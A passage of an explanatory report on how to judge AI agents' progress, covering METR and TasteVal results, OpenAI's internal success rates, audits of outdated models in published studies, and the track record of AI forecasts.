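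Developers' own estimates cannot replace the missing measurements, since participants in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of 2026, but METR has not established how large the benefit is now. Its experience also suggests that a failure can become harder to retest once people believe the technique works, because they don't want to be in the control group. The payment team could avoid this problem by recording now how long its engineers take to repair similar faults by hand.

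### Speeding up code that people had already optimised

METR (2026) compares AI agents with human labour by cost instead of using a control group. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and human labour would buy the same improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest described earlier, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

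According to their logs, the two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had made progress. But training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will appear to improve even if none of its ideas works. When METR reran the final programs, the older models' gains disappeared, while the newer models' gains shrank but remained. On this task, agents went from no real improvement to a small one in less than a year. A careless retest would have missed this change by crediting the older models with success.

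METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the newer models' changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or improvements of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. GPT-5.5 used its logs to identify slow data loading and rewrote that part in a way the maintainer admired, but most of its effort went into about 650 variants that largely rearranged a few settings. Some rejected changes depended on the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as a single check reached the required score.

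The horizons in dollars are much less certain than the percentages. METR's estimate that people spend $2,500 on each 1% improvement comes mostly from interviews with two contributors, who recalled about 140 hours of work on six records. That estimate gives Opus 4.8 a horizon of $3,300. The horizon falls to $120 if each 1% costs people only $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if each 1% costs $10,000. The agents' set-up was also inefficient, with experiments accounting for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But METR doubts that a better set-up would have found many more improvements.

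The agents started from the contest's 78th record, which already included some changes made by AI. METR also tried starting agents from the 12th record, when training still took five minutes, but found that the models had seen later solutions in their training data. Few engineers have spent two years looking for faults in the team's payment system, so it may have easier repairs left. METR also didn't test people working with agents, which is how most companies would use them.

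### Choosing and interpreting experiments

New problems gave a more favourable result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them private so that models could not train on them. The tested model proposed each experiment, and a separate agent, always running Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single high-end chip and reported back. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing.

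The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the expert's computing time divided by the model's when both reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 computing hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

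The same experiments show a much slower trend in the quality of the final result. Final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Over six months, the two trends imply that efficiency quadruples but the final score rises by only about a third. Diminishing returns can explain much of the difference. For example, if doubling the computation raises the score by 10%, a model that becomes eight times as efficient scores only 33% higher. Growth in final scores may also have sped up slightly without the statistical test detecting it.

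Which trend matters depends on why an attempt failed. If the agent was still making progress when it ran out of time or money, the three-month doubling gives good reason to try the next model. If it had stopped making progress with budget left, the slower trend is a better guide. The payment team can check whether the agent was still making progress at the end of its failed runs.

TasteVal also found in Claude Fable 5.1 the weakness that had misled the older models in the speedrun. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, while the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either,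 so this result doesn't set the models apart from the experts.

The tasks are tidier than most research because the model can check its score at any time. When the researchers hid the scoring on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically clear. But if both are real, hiding the scoring reduced the two models' multipliers by a similar proportion, so progress on untidy work could be just as fast, but start from a lower level.

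### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a negative result can influence decisions about whether a model is safe to release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had no human help, and assessors judged their work without knowing which group they were in. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

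Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

The trial cannot show that AI made no difference, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Those numbers are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (interval 0.74 to 2.62). That is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners over eight weeks. The trial did not test experts or later models, and the researchers recommend more tests in real laboratories as models and their users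 become more capable.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure agents' performance on real work far more often than outside researchers can, because their staff use agents every day. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported how often agents succeeded at tasks OpenAI researchers had given them. An AI classifier used records of the work to judge the outcomes and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

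In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so the number of interventions doesn't contradict the announcement. The payment team might likewise accept an agent that needs one hint per repair, and the team's twenty unaided runs are weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed.

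OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report, as cited in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

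| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

In October, the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours was only 11 points lower than for tasks half as long, but the rates in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by 54 points. Task length may explain part of that gap, since checking on a training run may take less time than writing code. Even so, a team that knows only how long its task takes a person lacks much of what it needs for a forecast.

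Agents can also be valuable even when they fail often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is a stated preference, not a measurement of output, and METR's first trial is a reason to treat it with caution. OpenAI's researchers can often discard a failed attempt with little loss, but the payment team can't if an agent has changed a live system.

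Google has released less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Google also published a chart of success rates by task length, like OpenAI's, but the chart covers only one period, so it cannot show whether agents are improving.

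### Naam's argument that benchmarks mislead

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these records to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that agents complete 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also extrapolates the horizon from benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that it doubles with every five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives about six hours for Google, 41 times the estimate from its records, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the estimate. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

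These multiples compare the companies' records with an extrapolation, because METR's public chart stops in spring 2026. According to Naam, METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that, the gaps are about 27-fold for Google and 15-fold for OpenAI. Both sets of gaps are large, and the true ones may lie between them, because the companies' newer models would probably score higher than Mythos on METR's tasks.

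#### Requests that no agent could fulfil

Benchmark designers try to remove unclear and impossible tasks, but nobody does this for the requests that researchers type during a working day. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change the main conclusions. But an 80% horizon depends heavily on how many requests are impossible. If one in ten is, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's current slope for Opus 4.5, the tasks would have to be about 40% as long for that. If one in five is impossible, the agent has to succeed at all the rest.

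The 50% horizon is much more robust, falling by only a quarter when one request in ten is impossible. A comparison at 50% would therefore measure capability better, while the 80% figure also depends on how clearly people write their requests and how well their tools work. The payment team has to deal with failures from both sources, but it can improve its requests and tools without waiting for a new model.

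#### Who would do the task

METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who already knows the code would need, it gives the same job a shorter length than METR would. Naam acknowledges this, puts the difference at up to tenfold, and points out that the gaps are larger than that. But a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about three- and fourfold, and a threefold correction would reduce them to about 11- and 14-fold. OpenAI describes its lengths only as estimates of the time a human would need, so it isn't clear which correction is right.

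The messiness of real work could explain much of what remains. In TasteVal, hiding the scoring roughly halved the models' efficiency, and METR's agents did worse on messier tasks. This supports Naam's practical point that agents at work can't yet take over tasks as long as the time horizons METR measured, though it doesn't make METR's measurements wrong.

#### Whether the gap is growing

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. METR's formula has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so the success rates for two task lengths are enough to estimate both. If we treat tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, the formula gives these horizons:

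| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

METR's horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, a rate that would give about 3.1-fold growth over the same seven months. The horizon on real work at OpenAI roughly matched this benchmark trend at 50% success but, as Naam says, grew much more slowly at 80%. The gap at 80% is slightly larger when measured against OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, that would mean 3.8-fold growth in seven months.

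The 80% row is much weaker evidence than the 50% row, because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Rounding in the published percentages alone could change either value by about three minutes. The October value matches Naam's partly by luck, since only Naam's includes an upward adjustment.

If the pattern is real, success improved faster on long tasks than on short ones. One possible cause is a steady share of impossible requests and tool errors, which limit success on short tasks however capable the model is. Another is that agents made little progress on some difficult kinds of short task. Naam's growing gap would mostly reflect problems with instructions and tools in the first case, and a limit of the models in the second. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by reading a sample of failed short tasks.

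#### Changes in what people delegate

OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Agent use per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, so people were almost certainly handing over work they used to do themselves. According to the September post, increases were particularly large in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table above.

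A change in the mix of tasks can raise the average success rate even if the models don't improve. If an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from a quarter of all tasks to three-quarters, the overall rate rises from 39% to 66%. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but only if the mix within each length stays the same.

The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI says its researchers now delegate more high-level and long tasks. As people trust agents more, they may hand over harder work, and the success rate may then stay flat while the models improve. That would make Naam's gap appear to grow faster than it does. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger. The company could find out by keeping a fixed sample of old requests and running each new model on it, as METR does with its tasks.

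The payment team can still use the November figures as a rough estimate of progress on real work. If the odds of repairing the fault grew as fast as OpenAI's odds of success on tasks of four to eight hours, the chance of repair would rise from 5% to 16% after seven months and reach 50% after about 16 months. That is somewhat longer than the estimate of about a year from the success curves. The chance of repair might improve faster than average, since OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. But those staff can use internal models before the public can, so an outside team may have to wait longer for the same result.

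## How old the models in published studies are

The payment team might also search for published studies of AI agents that repair software. If a study reports that agents fail, the team needs to know which model the researchers tested and when, because the result may already be out of date. In February 2026, for example, researchers at Oxford University reported that AI often gave members of the public wrong health advice. The journalist Kevin Roose pointed out that participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026). When the study was published, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2.

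### How far behind the frontier researchers test

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this lag across several fields. They searched a large research index for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model and reported numerical results. An AI model extracted the details, and they checked its work against a sample that two people had coded.

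For each paper, they took the most capable model tested and subtracted its ECI score from that of the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. By Naam's rule of thumb, 10.45 points correspond to about two doublings of the time horizon. Only about one paper in six tested the best model available.

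The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text stated when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. Many papers also called their model just "ChatGPT", which the researchers took to mean the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
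| Testing on the day of publication, if the paper gives no date | 14.84 |
| Testing a year before publication, if the paper gives no date | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date of testing | 3.52 |
| Without papers that mention "ChatGPT" but no version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |

The main figure is probably too high. The 180 days reflect the typical time between submission and publication, but researchers finish testing before they submit. If the tests took place earlier, fewer strong models were available for comparison, and the gap was smaller. The assumption about ChatGPT also makes the figure too high. The full text named the model in 189 of these papers, and the assumed model was further behind the frontier than the real one in 119 of them and never closer.

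The 3.52 points for papers with a stated date may not be typical either. Medical papers gave a date more often than programming papers (28% versus 5%), and researchers who record dates may choose their models more carefully. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that most researchers test models behind the frontier, but only a rough estimate of how far behind those models are.

The gap grew by about 4 points a year on average, though not steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2024 gap was probably small because GPT-4 was the most common model in that year's papers, and the best available models had improved little since its release. Reasoning models then raised the frontier quickly, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 remained the two most common choices in 2025.

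### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap into three parts. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and that of the best model available when it was tested. Tier lag arises when researchers use a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, although its developer already offers a stronger one from the same generation, such as GPT-4o. Configuration underspecification means not reporting settings that affect the result, such as whether the model could use tools.

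Tier lag is the hardest of these to measure. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a stronger sibling released within 90 days of it, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points on a capability index. But nearly two-thirds of those pairs were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart according to the researchers' dates. Using OpenAI's date for GPT-4, which differs by one day, excludes those pairs and lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability index, the median is zero.

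The evidence is clearer that papers often leave out settings. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Only 1.2% of full texts reported every relevant setting. If nine poor settings each cut a model's performance by a tenth and the losses compounded, only 39% would remain. This is only an illustration, because in practice one setting can partly make up for another.

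The payment team wouldn't have to wait for a new model before correcting any of these problems, because the stronger model or the better setting often already existed when the researchers ran their test.

### Negative results and general claims

About half of the abstracts (52.5%, interval 47% to 58%) draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, so readers often can't see the problem. The odds that an abstract does this have risen by about 23% a year. Someone who reads only that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" can't know that the researchers tested a small model without tools.

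Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in how far behind the frontier the models were in papers with negative and positive conclusions, after adjusting for field, year and journal. They had expected negative papers to use models further behind. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Negative papers lagged slightly more than positive ones in journals and slightly less among preprints (papers posted before peer review), but the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for chance. All of these differences were under two points except one, which was based on only 63 papers.

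So a negative conclusion doesn't by itself suggest that the researchers used an especially old model. But the same lag matters more for a negative result, because the next release may succeed where the tested model failed, while it can usually still do what the tested model did.

The audit does not show how often that happens, because Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies. They write that a finding is not necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier. A better model might fail in the same way, as GPT-5.5 did on ARC-AGI-3.

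### How old the models are at publication

Readers also have to allow for publication delay. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and counted the days from the release of each study's newest model to the study's publication.

| Type of publication | Number | Median age of newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
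| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

By the earlier estimate for a task of typical difficulty, a 5% success rate would rise to about 50% in 395 days, but only to about 7% in 56 days. These ages are for the newest model in each study, even if most of the results came from older ones.

Recently published studies can still test old models. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a public successor. Only seven studies identified a model precisely enough to tell which version the researchers had used.

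Researchers can add a newer model to a study before publishing it. One article tested an early version of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 on how well it followed guidelines for treating prolonged epileptic seizures. The authors later added GPT-5, which was about three weeks old when the article appeared. Iacono found only three studies that clearly reran their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a variety of topics and coded them alone, so these counts may not be typical of the field.

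A larger audit of medical research also found a growing lag. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records and estimated the age of the newest model wherever a title or abstract named one. The average age rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. Researchers switched to newer models, but this offset only about 56% of the ageing that would have occurred if they had kept using the same mix of models.

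Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median age was 21 months, compared with 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model, not the length of trials. Of the trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

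That last comparison is weak evidence because it includes only 22 trials and because the audit assumes that a study naming GPT-4 used the newest GPT-4 release available at publication. A slow trial that tested a version released two years before publication would therefore look up to date, so the length of trials may matter more than the audit suggests.

### Which claims age quickly

Claims in a single paper can go out of date at very different rates. Iacono distinguishes four kinds of claim and suggests how to check each.

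| Kind of claim | Likely ageing | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, rankings, "AI cannot" | Fast after a major release | Rerun the cases most likely to change |
| Refusals, speed and cost | Fast when the product changes | Test the current product |
| Types of error and their causes | Varies | Rerun typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slow | Ask whether the effect depends on what the model can do |

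In the Oxford trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three models or another source of help in ten medical scenarios. According to Nature Asia (2026), they concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care. That conclusion could go out of date quickly. They also read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. People will probably keep doing this, though a newer model might ask better questions and reduce the harm.

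Findings about people can also go out of date when a product changes enough. Times Higher Education (2026) makes this objection to a study of how students misused AI in 2024. The first reasoning models arrived that September and could do assignments that teachers had considered safe from AI.

A later study provides some direct evidence for Iacono's proposed classification. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

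By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of long texts. In one 2023 study, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake, but recent models rarely invent any.

These results support the view that claims about what AI cannot do soon become outdated. They are less clear about which kinds of findings last. Most of the lasting findings concerned models' preferences and judgment, such as AI judges favouring their own writing. But only three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers or raters (30%) persisted or grew stronger, not much more than the 22% for all 50 findings.

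The 44% is one of the few estimates of how often published findings stop holding for later models, but it probably overstates the rate for ordinary failures. Developers are more likely to notice and fix a widely cited weakness than an obscure one. Also, some of the 50 findings are about biases or other behaviour, not failed tasks.

A problem can also become more common after newer models have largely overcome it. UA.News' *Nowe modele AI niemal przestały wymyślać odwołania akademickie* quotes Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, as warning that invented references in scientific papers have become more common since 2023. This is probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

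### What researchers should report

Several checklists already include some of the missing details. CONSORT-AI is for clinical trials of AI, TRIPOD-LLM is for medical studies that use language models, and REFORMS, which has 32 items, is for any science that relies on machine learning. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these fully covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an existing model a set of tasks and score the answers. They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model, the date of testing, the reasoning mode, tools, prompts and the number of runs.

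They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model, the reasoning mode where there is one, or whether the claim is about the best AI or a particular class of model. Their separate specification instead requires the model and the date. Any minimum list should include the date, because assumptions about missing dates alone moved the audit's median gap from under 4 points to almost 15.

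A checklist works only if authors follow it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical studies in leading journals. Almost all the studies named the model version, but only half reported when the model was used, and only 6% reported whether it had web access.

Iacono suggests that when a journal accepts a paper, the authors add a note listing relevant new models. For an important claim that is likely to change, they would also choose a small set of cases in advance, rerun those on a successor model, and publish the new results beside the original ones, whatever the outcome. This takes much less work than repeating the whole study, though nobody has yet tested how well a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

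### Rewriting an abstract so that it stays true

Suppose the payment team finds this invented abstract in a journal article published on 18 June 2026:

> Large language models cannot diagnose intermittent faults in financial software. We gave AI the reports and logs for 120 faults, and it found the cause of 14%. When it was wrong, it usually named the last error before the fault as the cause. Engineers who started with the AI's diagnosis opened half as many log files as engineers who did not.

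According to the methods section, the researchers used the 18 July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini in March 2025, with one attempt per fault and no tools. The study has all three parts of the publication gap: newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already available, OpenAI offered the stronger GPT-4o, and the abstract omits the settings. By Iacono's measure, the model was 700 days old at publication.

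METR's time horizon doubles more than five times in 700 days at its current rate. On the curve for a task of typical difficulty, that would raise a 14% success rate to over 90%. But this is a forecast, and the researchers can't replace "cannot" with "can" unless they rerun the test. They can say what they found:

> In March 2025, we gave GPT-4o mini (version of 18 July 2024) the reports and logs for 120 intermittent faults in financial software. With one attempt per fault and no tools, it found the cause of 17 (14%). Most wrong answers named the last error before the fault as the cause. Engineers who first saw its diagnosis opened half as many log files as engineers who did not. We did not test larger models, reasoning models or agents that could run the software.

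The payment team can now learn very little about its own agent from the 14% figure. The error pattern is more useful, because the team can check whether its agent also blamed the last error in the log when it failed. The finding that engineers open fewer log files may hold longest. Doing so is dangerous with a model whose diagnosis is usually wrong, but sensible with one that is nearly always right. If the researchers have published their 120 faults, the team could run its agent on 20 of them before deciding whether the paper's result still applies.

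## The record of past forecasts

The payment team's best guess is that an agent will need about a year to go from fixing the fault one time in twenty to fixing it half the time. People have been predicting when AI will reach particular milestones since the 1950s, so the team can check whether such guesses are usually too slow or too fast. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, especially in mathematics. Many of the field's founders expected far too much, as did many people who predicted when machines would take over a particular job.

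### Forecasts that were too slow

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 | 12.7% (made in 2021) | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts (2022) | gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 (November 2025) | solution published in September 2026 |
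| Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January 2026) | at least 16 hours by April 2026, no firm figure since |
| Speed-up of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | about 2 times at Anthropic by October 2026 |

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a prize contest in 2021 in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the next few years. At the time, the best model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters' combined estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% that month, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025. They overestimated one score, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

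A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results. Four AI questions have been settled: olympiad gold and the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (a collection of exams), and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

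Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third among 421 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the model had also solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

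Nobody can score the original forecast yet, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the horizon doubled every 129 days from Opus 4.6 onwards, it would reach about 70 hours by the end of December. At the faster rate METR has measured since 2024, it would reach about 160 hours. So the correction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one noisy measurement.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific achievements. Five were things that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing in 2026, and five were harder things with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by the end of the year. By 13 August, four arguably had, as Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts:

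- finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old
- solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad
- making a simple visual novel
- producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not the written paper.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. No AI had organised a wedding, and it was unclear whether one could plan a child's birthday party.

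Forecasts of how much AI would accelerate AI research were also low. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that the METR team investigating Anthropic did not expect a substantial one. METR then found that the pace had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, well above Greenblatt's range.

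METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports an earlier pilot study that asked about a threefold acceleration. Experts gave it a median chance of 20.5% and superforecasters 18%, even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. A threefold acceleration has not clearly happened, so those forecasts may still prove sensible.

Forecasts were furthest off on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A year later, the median expert on a standing panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert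 AI Panel*). Spread evenly over the period, that would put the chance of success within ten months at about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

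### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until forty years later. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would bring an explosive development in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed such forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. One reason was that some researchers thought a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. They wrongly expected success at one well-defined task to carry over to everything else.

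Accounts of early AI forecasts often exaggerate how optimistic the field was. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than 50 years. Only 27% expected it within 20 years, and they were clearly wrong. The most extreme quotation, attributed to Marvin Minsky, promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but it comes from a magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied saying it.

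Driverless cars are the best-known recent example. In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent bet Lee that they would arrive sooner than Lee expected. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla launched its first small service in 2025. The technology had worked in some places for years. Waymo began offering the public driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020, but to expand, it had to add vehicles, test new cities and win regulators' approval.

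Forecasts about office work have had similar trouble. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold came true. The other four did not, including forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot show how often AI forecasts fail, and a forecast that misses its deadline may miss it by only a short time. In January 2026 Cherny said that AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

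### The grading of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The scenario contains many dated numbers, so they can compare how long each change took with how long they had allowed for it.

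*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that takes a year in the AI 2027 scenario would take about 18 months. The estimate is 58–66% if each category gets equal weight and 75% if the individual predictions are averaged.

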